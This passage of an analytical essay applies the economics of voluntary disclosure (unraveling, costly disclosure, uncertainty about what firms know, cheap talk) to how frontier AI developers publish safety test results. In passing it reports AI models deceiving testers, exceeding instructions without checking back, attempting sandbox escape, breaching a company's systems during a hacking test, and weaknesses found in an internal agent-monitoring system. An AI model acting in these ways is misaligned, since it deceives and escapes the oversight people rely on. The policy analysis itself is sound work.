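# The economics of voluntary disclosure applied to AI safety information

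## What AI developers know about risk and how outsiders learn of it

Voluntary disclosure is the publication of private information when no rule requires it. For example, a carmaker discloses voluntarily when it prints a good crash-test result in its brochure. Under mandatory disclosure, the law requires a firm to publish or report specified information. Economists have developed theories about when firms disclose voluntarily and what their audiences should conclude when they don't. These theories are relevant to the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, because these companies test their models for dangers before anyone else can and then choose how much of the results to make public.

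Suppose a company's tests reveal something alarming, such as its model deceiving testers or giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Nobody outside the company has seen the results. Laws in California and the European Union now require some reporting, but no rule requires the company to publish these results. Would outsiders find out, or at least be able to tell from the company's silence that something was wrong?

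OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had scrapped the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Because OpenAI gave this explanation after the newspaper's report, it is hard to say whether the company would otherwise have volunteered the reason for a missing October release.

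### What there is to know

AI developers have several kinds of safety information. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do severe harm. They usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developer intends, or instead deceives, cheats on tasks or tries to get out of its test environment. Developers also learn of incidents in testing and real use, and of safeguard failures, such as a phrasing that gets past a model's refusals or a monitoring system that misses bad behaviour. Their staff draw on all this information in internal risk assessments to judge whether to go ahead.

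*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes what safety information developers should report and who should receive it. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, accounts of safeguards and reports of incidents. The scheme also covers near misses and cases in which a company's own safety procedures failed or the company never adopted them. The paper notes that existing databases of AI incidents mostly record tangible harm from models already in use, so a bad result in a laboratory would not appear in them.

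Developers are the first to have nearly all safety information about their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, notes that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how models performed on internal tests, and that much of this information stays undisclosed. Outsiders can run their own tests, but only on models they can access. Building a comparable model to experiment on costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

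The gap between what developers know and what outsiders know is widest for models that a company uses in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using their own models to write research code, generate training data and evaluate other models, while policymakers and the public have little idea how capable those models are or how closely anyone supervises them. By November 2026, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain or control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

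A developer learns about its model's risks before outsiders do, but it may not be sure what the information means. Models sometimes perform worse in tests than in other settings, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that good scores on standard tests do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. A developer's private information is therefore best treated as noisy evidence about its model. People inside a company can honestly disagree about whether a result is alarming, and a company that wants to stay quiet can use that disagreement as an excuse.

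### How it gets out

Outsiders learn about risk most regularly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models to describe the models' abilities, tests and safeguards. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, in 1.5% of runs of one test. Anthropic stressed that it had designed the tasks to be impossible to solve from inside the sandbox. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, cited that rate and also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were at the time investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, many of them not yet public. Both figures can be true because companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Readers cannot work out the number of episodes from the percentage alone,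 or judge from the number alone whether the rate is high.

Developers also normally publish system cards when they release a model. A model that stays inside the company has no release date, so outsiders have no particular day when they would expect a card and notice that it was missing. There are exceptions. Anthropic, for example, published test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, including a marked jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

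In a safety framework, a developer sets out in advance which capabilities it would count as dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. Outsiders can learn from a framework what the company has promised to do about a bad result, but not whether it has had one.

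The promises are often loose. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company will "aim to" share information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the framework down for that sort of wording. According to Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), the Seoul commitments allow a company to withhold information that would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company makes that judgement itself. Frameworks also change after publication, and *Silent Revision* (2026) points to the Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower, a nonprofit monitor that has logged unannounced edits to company policies.

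Outside evaluators, the third channel, are independent organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices. Most have worked by sending questions to a model through the same kind of interface that customers use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for placing evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and describes two early trials. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a hacking incident, though they could not query the model involved.

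Anthropic has since given a METR team ongoing access of this kind. The company argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, but that evaluators can see the material and publish their conclusions. An early result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The agreement let METR state that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the findings relied on the removed material. Readers therefore know much more than they would about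 an undisclosed test, because they know that evidence is missing and roughly where.

Some information comes out without the developer deciding to release it. Employees talk to journalists, as they did to Mills, and victims report what happened to them. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a security breach. The following week, OpenAI announced that its own pre-release models had caused the breach during a test of their hacking ability (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). Victims can report only dangers that have already affected them, so outsiders would not learn of a worrying bioweapons test result this way.

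### Who could use it

Publishing safety information changes little unless readers act on it. A customer could choose the safer of two models, or keep a risky one away from sensitive work. An investor could sell shares in the developer, or pay less for them to allow for lawsuits and lost business. An insurer could raise the premium for a firm that builds on the model, or refuse to cover losses the model causes. All of these reactions eventually affect the developer's income.

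Regulators could use disclosed information to open an investigation, order further tests or write better rules. Belfield notes that a government with early warning of a powerful model could prepare its cyber defences before the release. Rivals could check their own models for a published flaw, so Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share risk information on condition that each contributes some. Rivals could also search the same documents for hints about costs and launch dates. Employees who see the results can argue for delay, resign or go to the press, while colleagues who don't see them can use a published card to question their managers.

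The general public has the least leverage over the developer and possibly the most at stake. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, such as a person whose face is used in a fake intimate image. That person never bought the product and has no contract to cancel. The public can vote, protest and press for laws, usually with help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that disclosure is much more likely to make companies accountable when it is public, because governments, journalists, civil society groups and researchers can then work on the same material.

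One document will rarely serve everyone who needs safety information, and even a two-hundred-page report can leave out what an insurer needs to know. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who have both spent decades on corporate sustainability reporting, point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026) that a model's benchmark scores may be useful to a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor or a policymaker.

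### Reading silence

In economics, private information is something that one side of a deal knows and the other side would like to know. The seller of a used car, for example, knows how it has run. He can assure the buyer that it runs well, but he would say so whatever its condition. He can also withhold the service record, but he can't safely forge it, because the buyer can check it with the garage that stamped it. Verifiable evidence is evidence like this, which a firm can withhold but cannot falsify without being found out.

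If a seller doesn't show a car's service record, the buyer can still learn something from that. Suppose there are 100 used cars, 50 of them sound and worth $8,000 each, and 50 faulty and worth $4,000 each. A buyer who knew nothing more would pay $6,000 for one picked at random. Every seller has a service record, but only 40 sellers of sound cars show it, along with 10 sellers of faulty ones, perhaps out of honesty. Of the 50 cars whose records aren't shown, 10 are sound and 40 are faulty. Each of these cars therefore has an 80% chance of being faulty, up from 50%, and is worth $4,800 on average.

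The inference weakens if records often go missing. Suppose half of all sellers, whatever the state of their cars, have lost the record, and the rest behave as before. Now 30 sound cars and 45 faulty ones come without a record, so the chance of a fault is 60% and the average value is $5,600. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, silence is bad news to the extent that sellers of faulty cars are more likely to be silent than sellers of sound ones. They are now only one and a half times as likely, down from four times in the first case. A buyer who has never heard of service records, or forgets to ask, draws no inference.

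To carry this over to AI it helps to have one number. Let the safety score, v, stand for how safe a model is, from 0 for the most dangerous to 100 for the safest, and let outsiders begin by thinking every value equally likely. Before seeing any evidence they expect 50. If a developer proves that its model scores 70, they believe 70. If they think that every developer with a score above 60 publishes and every other developer keeps quiet, then a silent developer's score lies somewhere between 0 and 60, and they put it at 30 on average. (A developer with a true score of 55 then has good reason to publish after all, which is where the unraveling argument begins.)

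Real AI models don't have a single safety score. A model may be harmless in biology but deceptive in workplace tasks, and two companies that both publish a sandbox-escape rate may have run quite different tests. A figure in a system card is also weaker evidence than a garage's stamp on a used car, because the developer picked the test, ran it and wrote up the result, though it is stronger than a seller's assurance. Outsiders often can't tell whether a particular test took place. Safety frameworks help a little. Nine of the twelve that METR examined commit the company to a schedule of evaluations, and a company that has promised to test before release will find it harder to explain a missing result by claiming it never ran the test.

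### Four views

Economists and policy writers disagree about what an AI developer's silence reveals and whether the law should require disclosure. One view is that silence reveals bad news: developers with good results will publish them, outsiders will assume the worst of the rest, and a legal duty to disclose would add little. Another is that bad results can stay hidden, because publishing has drawbacks and outsiders don't know what a developer has found, so they can't easily tell a company with an alarming result from one with an innocent reason for saying nothing. A third view is that the law must require disclosure because outsiders bear the harm, and customers and investors who are not in danger themselves have little reason to punish a company for endangering others, even if they understand the risk well. Others worry that required disclosure makes firms test less, since a company that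 must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to look.

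## The view that silence reveals bad news

If outsiders expect only developers scoring above 60 to publish, a developer with a 55 will publish too, rather than be taken for a 30. Outsiders should then lower their estimate of the developers who remain silent, which gives those scoring slightly below 55 a reason to publish as well. Economists call this process unraveling. It continues until every developer except the worst has disclosed, because outsiders would otherwise assume a silent developer is worse than it is.

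### The argument in numbers

Suppose outsiders begin by reading nothing into silence. They put a silent developer at 50, so every developer above 50 does better by publishing. Outsiders can work this out, so they infer that a silent developer scores between 0 and 50 and put it at 25. Every developer between 25 and 50 then has a reason to publish, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 12.5, then 6.25, and after ten rounds to about 0.1. Only a developer scoring exactly 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, since outsiders will put it at 0 either way.

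These rounds are steps in people's reasoning, not events spread over months. A developer with a score of 20 that can follow the reasoning to its end will publish immediately.

When publishing costs nothing, even a small gain in revenue is enough reason for a developer to publish. Let s, the audience weight, be the revenue a developer gains when its audience believes its score is one point higher. A developer that scored 20 but whose audience believes it scored 0 gains 20s by publishing, which is $20 million if a point is worth $1 million and $20,000 if a point is worth $1,000.

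The argument also works when scores are unevenly spread. If a group of silent developers have different scores, outsiders can't tell them apart, so they expect each one to have the group's average score, m. The best member has a score v above m and would earn s × (v − m) more by publishing, so it publishes and the group shrinks. A silent group can last only if all its members have the same score, and that score has to be the lowest possible. If they all scored 40, for example, a developer that scored 30 would also stay silent to pass for a 40.

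### Four papers

The idea grew out of George Akerlof's 1970 account of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad offer a price based on average quality, owners of better cars refuse to sell, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, pointed out that the owner of something good could have it certified instead of leaving the market. Owners of the best goods certify first, which lowers the average quality of the uncertified goods and gives owners of the next best a reason to follow. Viscusi's examples came from the job market, and he described the process as unraveling from the top down.

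Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, applied this reasoning to takeover law. Besides being forbidden to lie, a company that bids for another's shares may have to state why it wants them. This extra duty adds nothing if bidders would explain their reasons anyway.

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) generalised the result, showing that it holds even for a monopolist whose customers have never bought from him before and never will again. Such a seller has no competitors to stand out from and a strong incentive to mislead his customers. He sells apples in closed boxes that hold anything from 0 to 100. He may say nothing, or something vague, but he may not lie. If he says that a box holds "at least six" apples, a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said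 "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Being vague therefore gains him no more than saying nothing. By the same logic, a developer that reports only that its model stayed below a danger threshold gives readers reason to assume that it came as close to the threshold as the wording allows.

Grossman also considered quality that a buyer can't check directly. Nobody can easily verify how well a car was built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so a seller who knows the car is good can promise to pay if it does. Buyers can then be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could make a similar promise about damage that its agents do to a customer's systems, though the promise would be worth no more than the company could pay.

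Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out what counts as good news when evidence is noisy, as AI test results are. One result is more favourable than another if it leads every reader to a more optimistic view, whatever the reader believed beforehand. Suppose a safe model has a 60% chance of finishing a test with no escapes from its sandbox and a dangerous model has a 10% chance, a ratio of 6 to 1. The chance of three escapes is 5% for the safe model and 20% for the dangerous one, a ratio of 1 to 4. No escapes is the more favourable result because its ratio is higher. With more than two levels of safety, the more favourable result must have the higher ratio for every pair of a safer and a less safe model.

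Milgrom then set up what he called a persuasion game, in which a salesman holds several pieces of data and may report, blur or conceal each one but not falsify it. The game has one odd solution, in which the buyer resolves to ignore whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom ruled it out by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after every report, including unexpected ones. A buyer who sees precise and relevant data will then use it, and the salesman always ends up revealing everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom remarked that his proof was essentially Grossman's.

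### What has to be true

The result rests on five assumptions, and each of them supports a different step.

1. Outsiders can verify the evidence. If a developer with a score of 10 could claim a 90 and get away with it, a real 90 would have no way to stand out. Grossman's examples of checkable claims include the weight of a diamond and the medical school a doctor attended. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is not checkable, because nobody has defined "best". Verification may not have to be perfect, however. Some economists had argued that imperfect certificates stop the unraveling, but *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* gives a model in which sellers still sort themselves completely, once it takes account of how buyers decide whether to buy.

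2. Publishing is free. This covers the effort of explaining as well as the printing bill. A doctor who wanted a patient to appreciate his research on ulcers, Grossman observed, might first have to give the patient four years of medical training. Losses from handing secrets to a rival count too. Once publishing has a price, a developer only slightly better than the silent average will not bother.

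3. Everyone knows that the firm has the evidence. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom's buyer can even check the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can always tell when the salesman is holding something back. A firm that might never have run the test has an innocent explanation for its silence.

4. The audience draws the right inference and acts on it. People have to ask themselves why they are hearing nothing, and Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, found in laboratory experiments that they are often too generous. They also have to care. If customers correctly conclude that a model is dangerous and buy it anyway, s is zero and the developer gains nothing by publishing.

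5. Everyone agrees on which news is good. Grossman assumed identical buyers, who would all rank the possible products in the same order. Readers of a system card may not. A high score for finding flaws in software could attract a company that wants to test its own defences and alarm a government that is worried about attacks, so a developer can't tell which result silence will suggest.

### What follows for the law

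If these assumptions hold, a legal duty to disclose gives the public no information it wouldn't get anyway. Grossman drew that conclusion and added that such a duty could do harm. Securities law in the United States requires a company issuing new shares to disclose every fact that matters to a buyer. When something goes wrong, buyers can sue over a fact the company left out and search its records for evidence. To protect itself, the company discloses an enormous amount in advance, much of it irrelevant, and readers struggle to find what matters.

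He noted that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and that in that case searching for information and disclosing it affect people other than the buyer and seller. He told readers to treat his policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

Jin and colleagues set out the milder conclusion that governments can help make the theory's assumptions hold instead of compelling disclosure. They can ban false claims, support certification agencies and standardise the way firms present information. Some cities send restaurants a hygiene scorecard that the owner may put on the door, so posting it costs almost nothing and diners can trust what it says. Even so, most restaurants with such a card don't post it unless they have to. The equivalent measures for AI might be common test procedures, accredited evaluators and penalties for false statements about safety. A developer could still withhold a result,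 but it could no longer blame the cost of reporting or the lack of a credible way to report.

### The argument over securities law

The sharpest legal dispute about unraveling concerned company shares. American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to publish financial information since the 1930s. In *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors* (1984), the law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel asked why companies wouldn't publish it voluntarily. An entrepreneur who wants investors' money has to persuade them that the business is worth it. If he tells them little, they will offer less for the shares, and he bears the loss. He also has reason to disclose bad news, because investors who notice that he has left something out will assume it is worse than it is. He can hire an auditor to check the accounts, and a bank with a reputation to protect can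 vouch for the shares. A law against fraud also makes honest statements easier to believe.

Easterbrook and Fischel also answered the worry that ordinary people don't read company reports. Professional investors do read them, and their trading moves the share price. An amateur who buys at that price benefits from their scepticism without reading the reports. Easterbrook and Fischel were less confident about information that is useful beyond the firm. A company's figures help its competitors, and help investors judge those competitors, but the company bears the whole cost of producing them. It may therefore publish too little. They thought this was a better argument for mandatory disclosure than protecting naive investors, but did not think the evidence settled whether the existing rules were worth their cost.

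John Coffee replied in the same year's *Virginia Law Review* with *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System*. His main objection to the unraveling argument was that managers, not companies, decide what to publish. Managers paid in shares usually want a high share price, but those who plan to buy the company from its shareholders want a low price until they have bought it, and may withhold good news or mislead the market. Coffee also developed the point about information that benefits outsiders. Investors waste effort when they each dig up the same facts, while facts that would be useful to everyone may get too little research because nobody can charge all the people who benefit. Requiring the company to publish the information once costs less than having many analysts investigate it separately.

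Coffee accepts the theorem but denies that real firms meet its assumptions. The proof assumes a discloser who always wants the audience to think better of the product. An AI company might gain from revealing a mediocre test result if outsiders would otherwise assume a worse one, but the executive who decides may have a launch date to meet and expect to leave before anyone notices the omission. Coffee's point about wasted effort applies even more strongly to AI than to shares. Many analysts can at least study the same company from public sources, but outsiders can't repeat a developer's tests without access to the model, which they don't have before its release.

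Easterbrook and Fischel's answer about amateur investors is harder to apply to AI. An uninformed investor is protected because experts' suspicions have already lowered the share price. The price of a chatbot subscription doesn't fall when experts become suspicious of the model, so an uninformed customer has to learn of their suspicions some other way.

### The case for AI

AI still has several features that should help unraveling. The first is that there are few firms, so missing information is easier to notice than it is for a diner in a city with thousands of restaurants. METR found only twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and fewer compete to build the most capable models. Anyone who follows the field can remember the whole list, and will notice if one company's system card has no section on biological weapons.

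The people who follow AI safety disclosures are unusually well equipped to notice omissions. Unraveling requires only that some people reason about silence and that their reaction hurts the developer. Academic researchers, government testers and the security staff of large customers read system cards closely and can publicise an omission within hours. Monitors such as the Midas Project's already catch much smaller changes.

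Developers release new models several times a year, and readers expect a report each time. Earlier reports make omissions harder to excuse, because a company that gave a sandbox-escape rate for its last model can hardly claim to have no such test when it gives none for the next. Readers can also learn from incidents that reveal what a company had earlier kept quiet about.

Rivals' disclosures also add to the pressure to publish. Suppose four of five leading developers publish safety scores of 85, 70, 60 and 45, and the fifth publishes nothing. Even a reader who has never heard of unraveling can suspect that the fifth scored below 45, because with a 50 it could have avoided last place by publishing. Anthropic put some of this pressure on its competitors when it published a sandbox-escape rate for Claude Opus 5.5. A company whose model does better on a similar test can advertise the result,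 and a company that reports nothing leaves customers wondering. The pressure would be stronger if everyone ran the same test.

Milgrom's argument depends most on outsiders being able to detect that a firm is withholding something. Evaluators working inside the companies could make this possible. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close, since METR can tell readers when the company has cut evidence from a report.

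This reasoning works best for dangers that outsiders can name. Grossman noted that a buyer who cares about a few specific facts can ask the seller about them and take a refusal as bad news. He thought a disclosure law would be more useful when the buyer doesn't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects in a house. Outsiders know to ask about dangers listed in the companies' own frameworks, such as biological weapons, but before July 2026 few would have thought to ask OpenAI whether a model under test had broken into Hugging Face.

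## The view that silence can hide bad news

A developer can keep a bad result hidden even when outsiders reason perfectly about its silence. If publishing is costly, or if outsiders aren't sure that the developer has a result at all, unraveling stops before developers with the worst results disclose them. Economists worked out in the 1980s how far unraveling goes under these conditions.

### The price of publishing

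The disclosure cost, c, is what a developer loses by publishing, whatever the result, such as an auditor's fee or sales lost to a rival that learns something useful from the report. Suppose c is 10, in the same units as the safety score, and the audience weight is 1, so a developer gains one unit for each point the audience's estimate rises.

Outsiders who read nothing into silence estimate a silent developer's score at 50. A developer with a 55 no longer publishes, because it would gain 5 and pay 10. Only developers above 60 publish. Outsiders realize this and lower their estimate to 30, so developers above 40 publish. The estimate then falls to 20, and those above 30 publish. The cutoff keeps falling in smaller steps until it settles at 20. A developer with a 20 is left with 10 after paying to publish, the same as outsiders' estimate for a silent developer. Every developer below 20 does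 better by staying silent.

Algebra gives the same answer. If T is the lowest score that anyone publishes, silent developers average T/2. A developer at T gains T − T/2 by publishing, and this must equal the cost c, so T = 2c. For any other audience weight s, T = 2c/s. If the audience cares half as much, the threshold doubles from 20 to 40. With a weight of 1 and a cost of 50 or more, nobody publishes, since even a developer with a perfect 100 would gain only 50 over the outsiders' starting guess.

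Jovanovic studied costly disclosure by sellers in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), and Robert Verrecchia applied the idea to company managers a year later. In *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), a survey of the field, Verrecchia thought the most compelling cost of disclosure was the harm from giving away commercially valuable information. Anthropic gave that kind of reason when it cut evidence from METR's report on its research.

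Outsiders can still infer a good deal from this kind of silence. In the example, they know that a silent developer scored below 20, but they can't tell a 19 from a 1. That is a serious gap for AI, because a government might tolerate a model that scored 19 and want to stop one that scored 1. With a cost of 40, the threshold would be 80, and the silent group would also include many fairly safe models.

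Silence is weaker evidence of bad news when outsiders don't know what publishing costs a particular company. Suppose half of all developers face a cost of 10 and half a cost of 30, and outsiders can't tell which are which. Outsiders then rate a silent developer at about 22. Developers with the low cost stay silent below 32, but would do so only below 20 if outsiders knew their cost. A developer therefore gains if outsiders overestimate the damage that publishing would do it, which is a reason to be wary when a company cites commercial secrecy.

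Jovanovic found that sellers disclose too much, and that the best policy would be to subsidise sales without disclosure, not to force silent sellers to disclose by law. In the example above, four-fifths of developers publish and average 60, while the silent fifth average 10. Outsiders' average belief is therefore 50, the same as if nobody published, but each publisher has paid 10, so developers are 8 worse off on average. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, part of a Stanford course, Smith points out that a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Jovanovic urged care with his results, which seemed to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can lie.

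A more basic problem with applying this calculation to AI is that it counts only what developers earn. If a hospital reads a bad result and keeps the model away from patient records, publishing the result has prevented harm as well as redistributed money. Even in ordinary markets, the conclusion depends on whose welfare is counted. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, found that firms disclose more than is best for society as a whole, once the cost of disclosure is included, but less than is best for consumers.

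A firm that publishes nothing can also reveal its product's quality through its price. In Daughety and Reinganum's *Communicating quality*, better products cost more to make. A firm with a good product can then charge a high price and accept lower sales, which would not be worthwhile for a firm with a bad product that costs less to make. Customers can therefore infer quality from price. Price is probably a weaker signal of AI safety, because a developer spends much of its safety budget on research and testing before the first sale, and that spending doesn't rise with each query.

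### Not knowing what the developer knows

Company managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even though disclosing it would move the share price without hurting the business. Dye (1985) set out to explain this reluctance in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In his model, investors don't know whether the manager has the information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no information.

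Let the informed probability, p, be the probability outsiders assign to a developer having the evidence in question. Suppose p is 0.75 and publishing is free. Of 100 developers, 75 have a test result and 25 have none. Those 25 are no better or worse than the rest, so their models average 50.

Unraveling begins as before. If outsiders estimate a silent developer at 50, the informed developers above 50 publish and the 37 or 38 below it don't. Outsiders then average those 37 or 38 with the 25 who have nothing to publish, and lower their estimate to 35. Informed developers between 35 and 50 now publish too, and the estimate falls to about 33.4 before settling at 33.3. It stops falling there because the uninformed developers' average stays at 50 however many others publish.

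At that point, half of the 50 silent developers are hiding a result below 33.3. Those 25 average 16.7, the 25 uninformed developers average 50, and the two groups together average 33.3.

For any other p, the threshold T has to equal the average score of everyone who is silent:

T = [50(1 − p) + (T/2)(pT/100)] / [(1 − p) + pT/100]

The top line adds up the scores of the uninformed and of those in hiding, and the bottom line counts them. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives T² = (1 − p)(100 − T)². Write r for the square root of 1 − p, and this becomes T = r(100 − T), or

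T = 100r/(1 + r).

The share of all developers who stay silent is r, and the share of silent developers who are hiding something is 1 − r.

| Chance that a developer has a result (p) | Outsiders' estimate of a silent developer, and the threshold for publishing | Developers who stay silent | Silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
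| 0.96 | 16.7 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

Outsiders judge silence more harshly as p rises, and at p = 1 full unraveling returns. But it returns slowly enough that a developer with a score of 9 does slightly better by staying silent even if outsiders are 99% sure it has run the test.

Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's analysis and noticed a way a firm can reveal that it has been withholding information. Suppose a developer has a safety score of 25, where higher is safer, and keeps quiet because outsiders estimate it at 33. A researcher then reports a worrying incident, and outsiders lower their estimate to 15. The developer now gains by publishing its 25, but doing so reveals that it had the result all along.

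When cost was the only obstacle to disclosure, the silent developers were exactly those below the threshold, so outsiders could be sure that silence meant bad news. Here, a silent developer may have an excellent model that it hasn't tested. A customer who refuses to deal with any silent developer will avoid 25 that are hiding something and 25 that aren't. However, no developer with an above-average result hides it, because doubt about who has evidence can't raise outsiders' estimate of a silent developer above 50.

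A good reputation doesn't make a company more forthcoming either. Suppose everyone knows that one developer's models always score between 50 and 100. With p still at 0.75, the developer hides any score below 66.7, a third of the way up its range, and when it is silent, it is hiding a result exactly as often as any other developer. Outsiders should read its silence as bad news by that developer's standards. Smith derives the same result for company profits, showing that firms investors already know to be more profitable have no extra reason to disclose.

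In *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter came closer to the case of safety by making a firm's risk the hidden fact. In their model, investors dislike risk and aren't sure whether the manager has measured it. Managers disclose the risk if they find it is low and say nothing if they find it is high. More managers disclose when investors think managers are more likely to know the risk.

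The choice between the two models depends on what outsiders know about the firm. Smith suggests that cost is the better explanation when managers plainly have the information, as when a company blacks out parts of a contract it must file with the regulator. The uncertain-knowledge model suits drug trials, whose results arrive at times investors can't predict. A system card that leaves out biological weapons resembles the blacked-out contract if the company had promised to test for them. An AI model used only in-house is more like the drug trial, since few outsiders know which tests it has had or when.

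Both obstacles may be present in practice, and together they hide more than either does alone. With p at 0.75 and a disclosure cost of 10, the threshold rises to 44, compared with 33 for uncertainty alone and 20 for cost alone. At that threshold, about 58% of developers disclose nothing.

Much of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from employees who talk to reporters. Schaefer (2022) added leaks to Dye's model and found that they make bad news harder to hide but also give managers a stronger reason to try, because silence looks better when nothing has leaked. If any hidden result has an even chance of leaking, the threshold in the running example rises from 33.3 to 38.7, so more developers try to hide their results. Half of them fail, and the share of informed developers who succeed falls from 33% to 19%. Outsiders learn more overall, though a developer that has stayed silent for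 a few months without a leak gets more credit than it would if leaks were impossible.

A published testing schedule raises p directly, without this drawback. An evaluator with an employee's access could also confirm that a test never took place, which would let developers with no results to hide distinguish themselves from those withholding bad ones. Both remedies depend on companies not responding by testing less.

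### Claims nobody can check

The argument so far assumes that a developer can withhold evidence but not fake it. That assumption doesn't hold for much of what companies say about safety. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of communication into those that rule out lying and those that let people say anything, then studies the case in between, where people can lie but at some cost to themselves. Economists call unrestricted communication cheap talk, meaning that messages are free to send and nobody can verify them.

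Suppose a developer earns more when outsiders think its model is safer, and outsiders assign a safety score of 80 to a developer that says "very safe" and 60 to one that says "fairly safe". Every developer would then say "very safe", including one whose true score is 5. If the average true score is 50, outsiders should assume a score of 50 for any developer that says "very safe", and the same for one that says nothing. Silence is no longer bad news, because a developer with good news cannot prove it.

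Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, looked at the milder case in which the two sides want nearly the same thing. An AI developer might want the government to have a roughly accurate picture, since misplaced trust in a dangerous model could lead to a disaster that ruins the company. But suppose the developer wants the government to think the model is 5 points safer than it is. If the government believed exact figures, a developer whose model scored 50 would report 55. The government would learn to subtract 5, the developer would then add 10 instead, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

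A vague report can survive where a precise one can't. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In this example there can be at most three: 0 to 13.3, 13.3 to 46.7, and 46.7 to 100. The government responds to each report by assuming the middle of the range, which is 6.7, 30 or 73.3. A developer with a score of 13.3 wants the government to believe 18.3. Reporting the lowest range would leave the government 11.7 too low and reporting the middle one would leave it 11.7 too high, so the developer has no reason to prefer either. One with a 10 prefers to admit to the lowest range, because claiming the middle one would mislead the government by more than it wants. (The original proof that such ranges exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired; the theorem itself was correct.)

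The ranges are narrower at the bottom of the scale, so the government learns more about less safe models than about safer ones. If the developer wants its model to seem 25 or more points safer than it is, only one range is left, from 0 to 100, and the government learns nothing from its reports. A company's statement that a risk is "low" may therefore give some information to readers who think the company shares their fear of an accident, but none to those who think it would say so regardless.

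Verrecchia liked the theory because it matches how firms behave. They comment on everything, but a little vaguely. When firms do this, outsiders should pay more attention to the form of a statement than to whether there is one. If a company could have let an evaluator confirm its claim but chose only to assert it, outsiders can hold the missing confirmation against it, just as they can hold silence against it.

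### Two audiences

A developer's audiences may also disagree about which results are good news. A high score for hacking, for example, may please investors but alarm a regulator. De Meza (1984) argues in *Private disclosure* that when disclosure is free, an honest monopolist with identical, rational customers never withholds information that is useful to society. He adds that the monopolist may reveal too little if customers don't all rank the product's possible features in the same order.

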